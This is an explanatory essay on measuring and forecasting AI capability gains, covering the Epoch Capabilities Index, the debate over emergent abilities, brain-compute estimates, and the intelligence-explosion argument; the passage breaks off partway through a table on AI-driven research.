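Reasoning models routinely generate extra tokens to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The extra tokens help because a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in a row before it produces a token. By writing down an intermediate result and reading it back, it can take as many steps as the problem needs, like a person doing long division on paper.

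Developers teach a model to use its working well mainly through reinforcement learning. They give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises or programming tasks where the code must pass a test. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the approaches that succeeded more likely. This happens in post-training, the stage that follows pre-training on large amounts of text.

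To compare models over time, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is from the scores of AI models tested on several of them, so a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more. Epoch AI set the arbitrary scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and a ten-point gain does not mean the same increase in correct answers on every test.

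Comparing Meta's Llama 2 models gives an idea of how training compute alone affects the index. All of them were trained on two trillion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size. In Epoch AI's data, the 7-billion-parameter model scores 98 and the 70-billion-parameter model scores 114, so ten times the compute raised the score by about 15 points. The 34-billion model scored a point below the 13-billion one, but the margins of error are wide enough to explain that.

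Much also depends on how a developer spends the compute. Meta trained the smallest model of the next generation, Llama 3, on about 15 trillion tokens. Training this 8-billion-parameter model took slightly less compute than training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the smaller model scored 116. It learned from far more text than it would have under Hoffmann's rule, but that rule minimises only training compute, and the 8-billion model takes about a ninth as much compute to run as the 70-billion one.

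### Did progress speed up after 2024?

The best reasoning models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without reasoning. Epoch AI fitted the slower line to ten models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the faster line to 13 models from September 2024 to June 2026. The difference between the two rates therefore includes the effect of anything else that changed between those periods, such as budget size or data quality.

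Models that share a base allow a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and, less than four weeks later, a reasoning model called R1, trained from the same base. V3 scores 133 and R1 scores 140. In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released two versions of a model with 235 billion parameters. The version that reasons scores 145, and the one that answers directly scores 139. Learning to reason therefore added about six points, or a year of progress at the earlier rate. This explains the initial jump, but not why the best reasoning models then improved so much faster.

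Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found that progress had sped up on three: an index of mathematics tests, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each of the three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted later results best, although several other curves did nearly as well. The report doesn't attribute the faster progress to reasoning alone, because laboratories began using more compute to produce answers and more reinforcement learning at about the same time.

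Progress didn't accelerate on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a change. Still, the three measures on which progress accelerated consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in law or history may have been slower than the index suggests.

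The date of the change is uncertain too. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the rate rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15, five months before the first reasoning model appeared. In both analyses, the rate of progress roughly doubled, but neither establishes the cause.

### GPT-5 and the size of training runs

Progress in AI probably does not depend on training compute alone. GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI and GPT-4.5 scores 138, but GPT-5 very likely took less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 a little over five months before GPT-5. In earlier generations, from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4, OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold each time. Another such increase would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP, by the estimate in *Where have the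 really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer.

GPT-4.5 was a very large model with little reasoning training. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had judged it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. Yet GPT-4.5 scores about three points higher than that model on the ECI, so a broad average can hide a weakness in the work customers most want.

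Epoch AI attributes the reversal to how little compute post-training had used. Until 2024, most laboratories used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The new reinforcement-learning methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's example, a model that would once have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark. OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it would have needed more time, more experiments and more problems to train on than it had while rivals were catching up.

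Like GPT-5, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 took less than three times its training compute. One of them, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, scores 147 on the ECI, compared with 126 for GPT-4. If scores rose with compute at the same rate as among the Llama 2 models, a threefold increase would account for about seven of those 21 points. That rate may not apply to more capable models, but it suggests that most of the gain came from better methods, better data and extra compute used when answering.

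The comparison covers only the final training run, so it doesn't show that computing power had stopped mattering. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went into experiments, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also expected the exception to be brief. By one estimate, laboratories were increasing reinforcement-learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement-learning compute that starts at a hundredth of the pre-training budget equals it in eight months, and increasing it further is then as expensive as increasing pre-training compute.

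In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore thought that this pace could not last much more than another year, and in its December review it warned that the exceptional progress of 2024 and 2025 might soon slow. The index's rise had not slowed by June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162, almost exactly on the straight line. The index cannot show whether laboratories kept the pace through larger training runs or better methods. The size of a run is also becoming harder to define, because a large model can generate training material for a smaller one, and researchers have not agreed whether to count the large model's compute towards the smaller one's total.

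## Do new abilities in AI models appear suddenly?

The dispute over sudden abilities began with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Until then, adapting a language model to a new task usually took further training on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put examples in the prompt, a method called few-shot learning. For translation, the prompt might contain thirty English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then one more English sentence for the model to translate. The model's parameters don't change, so whatever it picks up about the task comes from the prompt.

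*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this behaviour as "mostly absent" in GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, which was more than 100 times smaller. GPT-3 did well on many tasks. On analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, it scored 54% with instructions alone and 65% with examples in the prompt, while the average applicant scored 57%. Smaller versions of GPT-3 gained much less from the examples.

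Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found fairly smooth improvement with size on most tasks. In one test, people read short news articles and guessed whether a person or a model had written them. They were right 76% of the time for the smallest model and 52% for the largest, which is close to chance. Accuracy mostly declined gradually across the sizes in between.

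*Large Language Models and Emergence* reports that on three-digit addition, a model with six billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. There was no model between the last two, which differ thirteenfold in size, so these results don't show whether the score rose suddenly or steadily between them.

A small experiment with the same family of models shows why people can describe the same results as either sudden or gradual. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), researchers asked the models who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest models gave almost no probability to the right answers, larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest answered both correctly. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with model size, even though the answers seem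 to show distinct stages of understanding.

### The case for sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of abilities like addition that are emergent by their definition, absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Plotted against training compute, performance stays near chance over a wide range and then rises well above it. These are some of the points at which they reported the rise:

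| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written working in eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Benefiting from written reasoning in maths problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
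| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

On the test in the last row, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance when given a single example, even at their largest sizes. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was GPT-3's design, which reads text only from left to right, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design but used about five times as much compute as Chinchilla, and it scored well above chance, which no one would have predicted by extending the flat line from the smaller models.

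The threshold for an ability can change with a model's design and training, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Writing out the steps began to help with eight-digit addition in a model trained specifically to do so, with about 3,500 times less compute than GPT-3 needed for four- and five-digit sums. Training Google's models to follow instructions made those with eight billion parameters worse and those with 68 billion better, but another group soon got the benefit in smaller models of a different design.

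Wei and colleagues also checked the loss on six of their tasks. It improved even for small models whose scores stayed near chance, so these models were getting better in a way the scores didn't measure.

### Did the scoring create the jumps?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this explained many of the jumps. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model's loss on each digit halves with each tenfold increase in model size. The chance of getting a digit right is e^(−loss). If errors are independent, the chances multiply, as in any task where every step must succeed, so the chance of getting the whole answer right is the chance for one digit raised to the fifth power.

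| Relative size | Each digit right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 88% | 54% | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 94% | 73% | 0.3 |

The share of whole answers that are right starts near zero and then climbs quickly, although accuracy on individual digits doesn't jump. Even so, the climb in this made-up example would look like a sudden jump only if there were also gaps in the data. On a test of 50 questions, the smallest model would score exactly zero about seven times in ten. If it did, a laboratory that had trained only the first and fourth models would report a jump from zero to 54%. Schaeffer and colleagues include both small tests and too few large models in their explanation.

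Multiple-choice questions can have a similar effect, even though they don't require a long answer. A model scores a point if it gives the correct option the highest probability. If that probability rises from 24% to 28% while the other three options share the rest equally, the model's answer changes from wrong to right. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this as a smooth hidden score crossing a threshold. On a test with thousands of questions, though, the total score jumps only if many answers change at about the same model size.

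Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance on the longer answers rose sharply when they required the whole answer to be right, but improved steadily when they scored the same outputs by how many digits needed correcting. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got more whole answers right than expected by chance. For arithmetic, this is strong evidence that the apparent jump came from how performance was measured, because only the scoring and the number of questions changed.

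They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many research groups. To find possible jumps, they divided the total change in a score by the size of a typical step between models. Scores of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 80 give about 50, while an even climb from 0 to 80 in four steps gives 4. At most five of the 39 scoring rules ever produced a high value. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two rules, one requiring an exact match with the right answer and the other requiring the model to pick the right option.

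That 92% is weaker evidence than it looks, because if most BIG-Bench results use those two rules anyway, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a better test with Google's LaMDA models, keeping the tasks the same and changing the scoring rule. When they rescored multiple-choice tasks by the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

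Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the photographs whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Requiring a model to classify several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake also produced a jump. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that scoring rules caused the jumps reported in language models.

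Schaeffer and colleagues write that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but they don't say that language models can't have such abilities. They also could not query several of the models concerned. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

### A tipping point in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on twelve sets of questions and plotted each score against the model's loss instead of its size or compute.

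Models with the same loss got similar scores, whatever their size. This helps explain why the thresholds Wei and colleagues found vary so much between model families. A smaller model trained on more and better text can reach a given loss with less compute, and Meta's LLaMA-13B beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU.

On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of maths problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. To check whether the scoring method caused this threshold, Du and colleagues rescored both sets of exam questions by the probability the model gave to the correct option and by the Brier score, and the threshold remained with both.

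They also explained why a model's continuous score can improve even if it has learned nothing about the questions. On an exam where each of four options is correct equally often, a model that always answers A with complete certainty gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option a 25% probability gets 0.75. The second model is better calibrated but knows no more of the answers, so only scores below 0.75 count as progress. When Du and colleagues applied the equivalent baselines to four BIG-Bench tasks where Schaeffer's team had found smooth improvement, only the largest model beat chance. They had to infer how Schaeffer's team had scaled its scores, so this part of their reply is less certain.

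The probability a model assigns to the correct answer can mislead in a similar way. As the model gets better at English, it assigns higher probabilities to all four options, including the wrong ones. Its exam score depends on the difference between the probability of the correct option and those of the wrong ones. In one earlier study that Du and colleagues cite, that difference emerged only near the end of training.

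This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring can't explain every late improvement, but it is limited. Du and colleagues used twelve tests, but they used continuous scores only on the two sets of exam questions and still required an exact answer for the maths problems. The multiple-choice format alone doesn't explain the delay, because scores on RACE, a reading test in a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the tests that showed late improvement are simply harder.

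The researchers could not confirm the tipping point in other developers' models either. Even the largest model in the public Pythia family scored no better than chance on the relevant tests, and Meta hadn't published the intermediate versions of LLaMA that they needed. The tipping point of 2.2 applies only to their own mixture of text and way of dividing it into tokens.

They also found that scores climb "gradually" after the tipping point rather than jumping. Anyone who extends the flat part of the line will still fail to predict that climb, which is the unpredictability that Wei and colleagues had in mind. But it doesn't mean that a model goes from knowing nothing to passing the exam all at once.

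### What changes inside a model during training

Another possibility is that many of the late improvements share a cause. Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, concluded that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of learning from the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. If so, many test scores rise because a model gets better at using examples, not because it acquires dozens of separate skills at different thresholds. This doesn't explain how learning from the prompt itself begins.

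Part of the answer is a circuit called an induction head, which completes repeated patterns. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text and "Marie" appears again later, the circuit raises the probability of "Curie". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats the induction head as the prototypical circuit of a language model.

The circuit combines two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The first marks each token with the one before it, so "Curie" is marked as following "Marie". The second, in a later layer, searches for earlier tokens that followed the current one and copies them. A network with a single layer can't do this, because the second step needs the result of the first.

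Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these circuits form within a short stretch early in training, at the same time as models become much better at using earlier text. In small models, interfering with the circuits changed this ability. For large models, the evidence is mainly that the circuits form when the ability improves.

This sudden internal change happens within a single training run, in both large and small models. Because it comes early in the run, nearly every finished model with at least two layers has gone through it, so it can't by itself explain why a 175-billion-parameter model adds correctly and a 13-billion-parameter model doesn't.

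Grokking is a more dramatic example. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) summarises the original experiments, in which researchers trained small networks on modular arithmetic, which is like addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The networks soon memorised the training examples but could only guess at sums they had not seen. After many more passes through the same examples, they suddenly got the unseen sums right.

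Later studies found that the network had been gradually developing a general method for doing the sums long before its test score rose. In a simplified mathematical model of a two-layer network, memorising and generalising are competing stable states, and training can switch the network from one to the other, much as cooling turns water to ice.

Large language models learn under different conditions from the small networks, which saw the same few examples over and over. Du and colleagues never repeated 93% of the documents in their training text. A model that sees most of its text once has little chance to memorise all of it first. Du and colleagues suggest that it might still memorise some patterns, such as sums, and later learn the rule behind them, but they didn't test this. Grokking shows that a flat score can hide steady progress, but it is weak evidence that the flat scores of large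 models do so.

Hong and Hong looked for a sudden change in a model learning ordinary language. They trained a model with only 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and tracked the length and variety of its words and how many were real. They report a distinct point early in training at which the model went from producing random fragments to producing coherent words, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual there.

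They present this as an answer to Schaeffer and colleagues because they consider their measures continuous. But a six-letter word counts as real only if all six letters are right, so counting real words is also all-or-nothing scoring. The result also comes from one small model and one small body of text. It suggests that researchers can study abrupt changes with little computing power, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a model with billions of parameters becomes ten times larger.

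Change can also be both smooth and sudden, because many small jumps at different points average out to a smooth curve. Michaud and others proposed a hypothesis of this kind, in which larger networks learn more of the discrete pieces that make up the skill of predicting text. Schaeffer and colleagues found it interesting but unproven.

### When is a jump emergence?

Physicists and complexity scientists disagree about whether any of this should be called emergence. McKenzie thinks Wei and colleagues made the comparison with phase transitions concrete and rigorous. *Large Language Models and Emergence*, by David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, argues that most of the literature has missed the point. It cites *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of around 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with the abrupt appearance of an ability.

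Krakauer and colleagues argue that abruptness is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Their criterion is whether a simpler description of the system becomes possible. Water consists of molecules, each with its own position and speed, but an engineer can predict how it flows from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and density, without referring to individual molecules.

To claim emergence in a language model, a researcher would have to look inside it and find a small number of internal variables that explain what the model does, without anyone having to track its billions of parameters. Krakauer and colleagues list five signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present.

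1. Adding more components produces a new internal organisation.
2. The system goes through a rapid change, such as a phase transition, and needs a new description afterwards.
3. The system forms compressed representations and uses them.
4. It finds a new set of basic elements from which it can build up everything else.
5. What it learns on one task works on different ones.

One test case for Krakauer and colleagues is a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It appeared to form an internal map of the board, which would be a compressed model of the game. But another study found that the map amounted to a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network relied on it to choose moves was weak. Krakauer and colleagues therefore leave the question open. They are more encouraged by a study in which a network's loss dropped abruptly as it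 acquired an internal representation of grammar.

They also question the comparison with boiling water. Temperature is a single quantity that a physicist can raise while keeping everything else the same, but the "scale" of a language model combines parameters, text and compute. The text is also full of human knowledge, whereas a crystal gets its electrical properties from simple atoms that nobody arranged for that purpose. If a model learns to add after training on millions of worked sums, the ability may be better described as "trained" than "emergent".

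This criticism is mainly about explanation. Krakauer and colleagues don't deny that GPT-3 could add and its smaller versions couldn't. That difference is a qualitative change in practice, whether or not the network reorganised itself. Their standard matters more to someone who wants to know why the change happened or whether the ability will work reliably on unfamiliar problems.

### Steady trends and leaping tests

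The models in these studies are several years old, but the same contrast appears in current measures. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates the length of task, measured by how long those people take, that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The task length has doubled about every three to four months since 2024, which is fast but fairly steady growth. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has also risen along a fairly straight line since late 2024.

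These measures change steadily partly because of how people build them. An agent either completes a task or doesn't, but METR's tasks range in length from seconds to many hours, so a better model completes only some of the tasks that a weaker one failed.

Even on tasks of one length, models move gradually from usually failing to usually succeeding. The tasks a model completes 80% of the time are only a quarter to a sixth as long as those it completes half the time. If success falls off at the same rate for longer tasks, raising it from 20% to 80% on tasks of a given length requires the time horizon to grow 16- to 36-fold. That is four or five doublings, or about a year to a year and three quarters at recent rates.

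Scores on a single test can rise much faster. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup the foundation uses to compare models like for like.

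How sudden this looks depends on the scale. If we treat the score as a chance of success, the odds rose from about 200 to 1 against the model to about 5 to 3 in its favour. They grew roughly threefold a month both from March to July and from July to September, which is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Nobody could have drawn this line in March, though, and three results from two companies are too few to establish a trend.

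We also can't tell from the leap what more compute does, because too much else changed. Brown and colleagues varied the size of models within one family, and Du and colleagues kept the training text and model design the same. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra come from different companies, which use different data, different amounts of reinforcement learning and different amounts of computing for each answer. Once a test is public, developers can also train models on similar problems.

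The software around the model, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, also affects scores. It builds the prompts, runs tools and keeps track of what has happened so far. On the same day that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long records of earlier steps. The model was the same, so the 37-point gap came from the setup alone. To isolate the effect of compute, a laboratory would have to train several models of different sizes with the same data and methods, then test them with the same harness and the same budget for each answer. Companies rarely publish such a series for their best models.

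### Sudden for whom?

Schaeffer and colleagues rightly recommend continuous scores for forecasting, but they also accept that the best score depends on what people want. A five-digit total with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant, so exact-match scoring measures what matters to them, and they don't see the steady fall in the number of wrong digits. A translator who edits a model's rough drafts would notice gradual improvement, because each mistake the model avoids saves a little time.

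People also experience progress in AI through separate releases. In the five-digit example, a customer who moves from a model of relative size 10 to one of size 1,000 sees correct answers rise from 8% to 54% without using any model in between. The change is sudden for that customer, even if a researcher with access to every intermediate model would see gradual improvement.

How large a model must be to be useful depends on how reliable it needs to be. In the same example, a model a thousand times larger than the smallest one gets more than half its answers right, which is useful to someone who can easily check each answer. Getting 99% right takes a model about a billion times larger than the smallest. Someone who can check the answers would therefore notice a breakthrough long before someone who has to trust them unchecked.

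## Can further thresholds in AI be predicted?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent three decades predicting when machines would match people. He estimated how much calculation the human brain does, then projected the falling price of computing to find when an affordable machine could do as much. He treated the brain's computing power as a threshold that anyone can locate in advance. Later writers have looked for thresholds in human evolution, in the use of AI for AI research, and in the test scores of small models.

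### The brain as a yardstick

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. He estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

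Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Its chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the check could have supported almost any estimate.

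Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* how his estimates of the brain's computing power changed over the years. In the early 1970s he put it at 10¹² operations a second and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a machine that fast in ten years. By the mid-1980s his estimate was 10¹³, and he expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by volume instead of by number of neurons, which gave 10¹⁴, and he expected a $1,000 machine to reach that by about 2030.

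Moravec's hardware forecasts held up well once he stopped counting on a crash programme. By 2020 a GPU costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10¹⁴ operations a second, ten times what he had forecast for that price. The comparison somewhat overstates the GPU's performance, because its peak speed applies to a narrow kind of arithmetic and Moravec had a general-purpose computer in mind.

Joseph Carlsmith made the most careful attempt to update the estimate, for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

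Carlsmith's main method is to count signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. A simple model of one signal's effect on the next neuron takes about one operation, but he allows up to 100 in case the model leaves something out. This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks that learning fits within the same range and that the brain's other forms of signalling add little, because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

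Carlsmith also revisited the retina, which does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating movement and adjusting to different light levels. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from these networks to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that his main range is too low, because the networks may use far more operations than the task requires.

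A third method uses the Landauer limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at body temperature. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations per second than that.

| Estimate or machine | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Moravec's estimate for the brain, 1990s | 10¹⁴ |
| GPU costing about $10,000 in 2020 | up to 10¹⁴ |
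| Carlsmith: more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ |
| One Nvidia Rubin chip, 16-bit numbers | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, 2020 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 40,000 Rubin chips | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Carlsmith: under 10% chance that a machine needs more | 10²¹ |

A Rubin chip is four times as fast as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. According to Nvidia, a site with 40,000 of these chips uses 100 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt site could exceed even his cautious figure of 10²¹ operations per second.

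The comparison involves memory as well as speed. Moravec guessed that each synapse stores about one byte, or 100 trillion bytes for the whole brain. A Rubin chip has 288 billion bytes of fast memory, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*, so about 350 chips would hold that much. The online essay *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* argues that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about the speed of one gaming card, is a conservative upper bound on what artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with a person's range of abilities, would need. A commenter replied that only a few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment, and that GPUs handle such scattered activity very differently from the brain.

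Even allowing for memory, enough hardware existed before anyone knew how to use it. In 2020, Fugaku had 400 times the computing power in Carlsmith's central estimate. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 the same year, and it got one in five three-digit additions wrong. Carlsmith warned that his estimate covers only running a system, and that creating one is a substantial further challenge. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for instance, trained on about five million games of Go, far more than any person could play.

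Training compute doesn't reveal a threshold either. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ operations by the age of 18. GPT-3's training took about half that many, and the largest training runs of 2025 took more than 150 times as many. Models overtook people at some tasks early in this range and at others late or not at all. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) see such a gap between the compute used by brains and by training runs as a sign that training algorithms can still become much more efficient.

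Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held the opposite view in the 1970s. He thought that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec's view has held up better, since nobody has run modern AI on a computer from 1974. But Moravec also thought researchers would use increasingly powerful computers to develop the algorithms, so the brain estimate is a poor way to predict dates. It gives a rough idea of how much computing is enough, but not of how long people will take to find the software.

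### Humans and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare human and chimpanzee brains on the website If Anyone Builds It to argue that thresholds in intelligence exist. They mention only that human brains are three or four times as large, with a more developed prefrontal cortex and some differences in wiring. Humans have no extra "engineering" module that explains why they can go to the moon. Our ancestors' brains grew slightly at each step, yet a vast gap in ability opened up quickly by evolutionary standards.

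The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, which is a small increase by the standards of AI. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate. That is roughly six threefold increases in four years. The models improved a great deal, but none of those increases produced a gap like the one between the two species. Parameters and brain tissue aren't equivalent, so this doesn't rule out such a gap appearing later.

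In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to this argument that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the abilities on which people now compare them with humans, such as inventing technology. A chimpanzee's near-total lack of engineering skill is therefore weak evidence of how well a brain of that size could do if evolution had selected for engineering all along. AI developers select for useful abilities in models of every size. On this view, part of the gap between chimpanzees and humans comes from a change in what evolution selected for, so AI shouldn't show the same jump.

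The reply is stronger for abilities that developers train directly. They now reward models for solving mathematics and programming problems, so those skills should improve at every size. But GPT-3 learned to use examples in a prompt even though its training only rewarded predicting text. An ability that nobody selects for could still appear late and surprise people, much as engineering did in human evolution.

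Culture is another explanation for the gap. People with brains about as large as ours lived for more than 100,000 years before anyone farmed or wrote. A modern engineer relies on what thousands of earlier people worked out, and an equally clever person who grew up alone would build very little. If culture explains the gap, the crucial change may have been a modest improvement in learning from others, which let knowledge accumulate over many generations while brains stayed much the same.

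AI models start with much of humanity's accumulated knowledge because they learn from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may therefore not be thresholds for AI as they were for people. But Moravec noted in 1998 that developers can copy what one machine has learned into another, which animals cannot do. A system that kept learning on the job and shared the results with all its copies would accumulate knowledge much faster than a human society.

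Another possibility is that chimpanzees' abilities are unusually uneven. They have excellent vision, movement and social understanding but can hardly use symbols, so adding that missing ability made the others far more useful. Computers have handled symbols well from the beginning, so they can't repeat this jump. But AI systems may be uneven in other ways, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest long-term memory and continuous learning as possible missing abilities.

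Humans are the only case, so nobody can tell which of these explanations is right, and they imply different thresholds for AI. If size was decisive, a model a few times larger might cross the threshold, but if symbols were decisive, AI has already crossed it. The human example makes sudden gains in ability more plausible, but it gives forecasters nothing to measure. Yudkowsky and Soares add that their wider argument about the danger of AI doesn't depend on a sudden jump.

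### When AI does the research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Whether it would follow depends on how quickly research gets harder.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, illustrate this with a simple model in which AI systems do all the research and the amount of hardware never changes. At first there is one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers, because the easy discoveries come first, and the outcome depends on how many more are needed.

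| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Time | Papers needed if each takes 1.5 times as many | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
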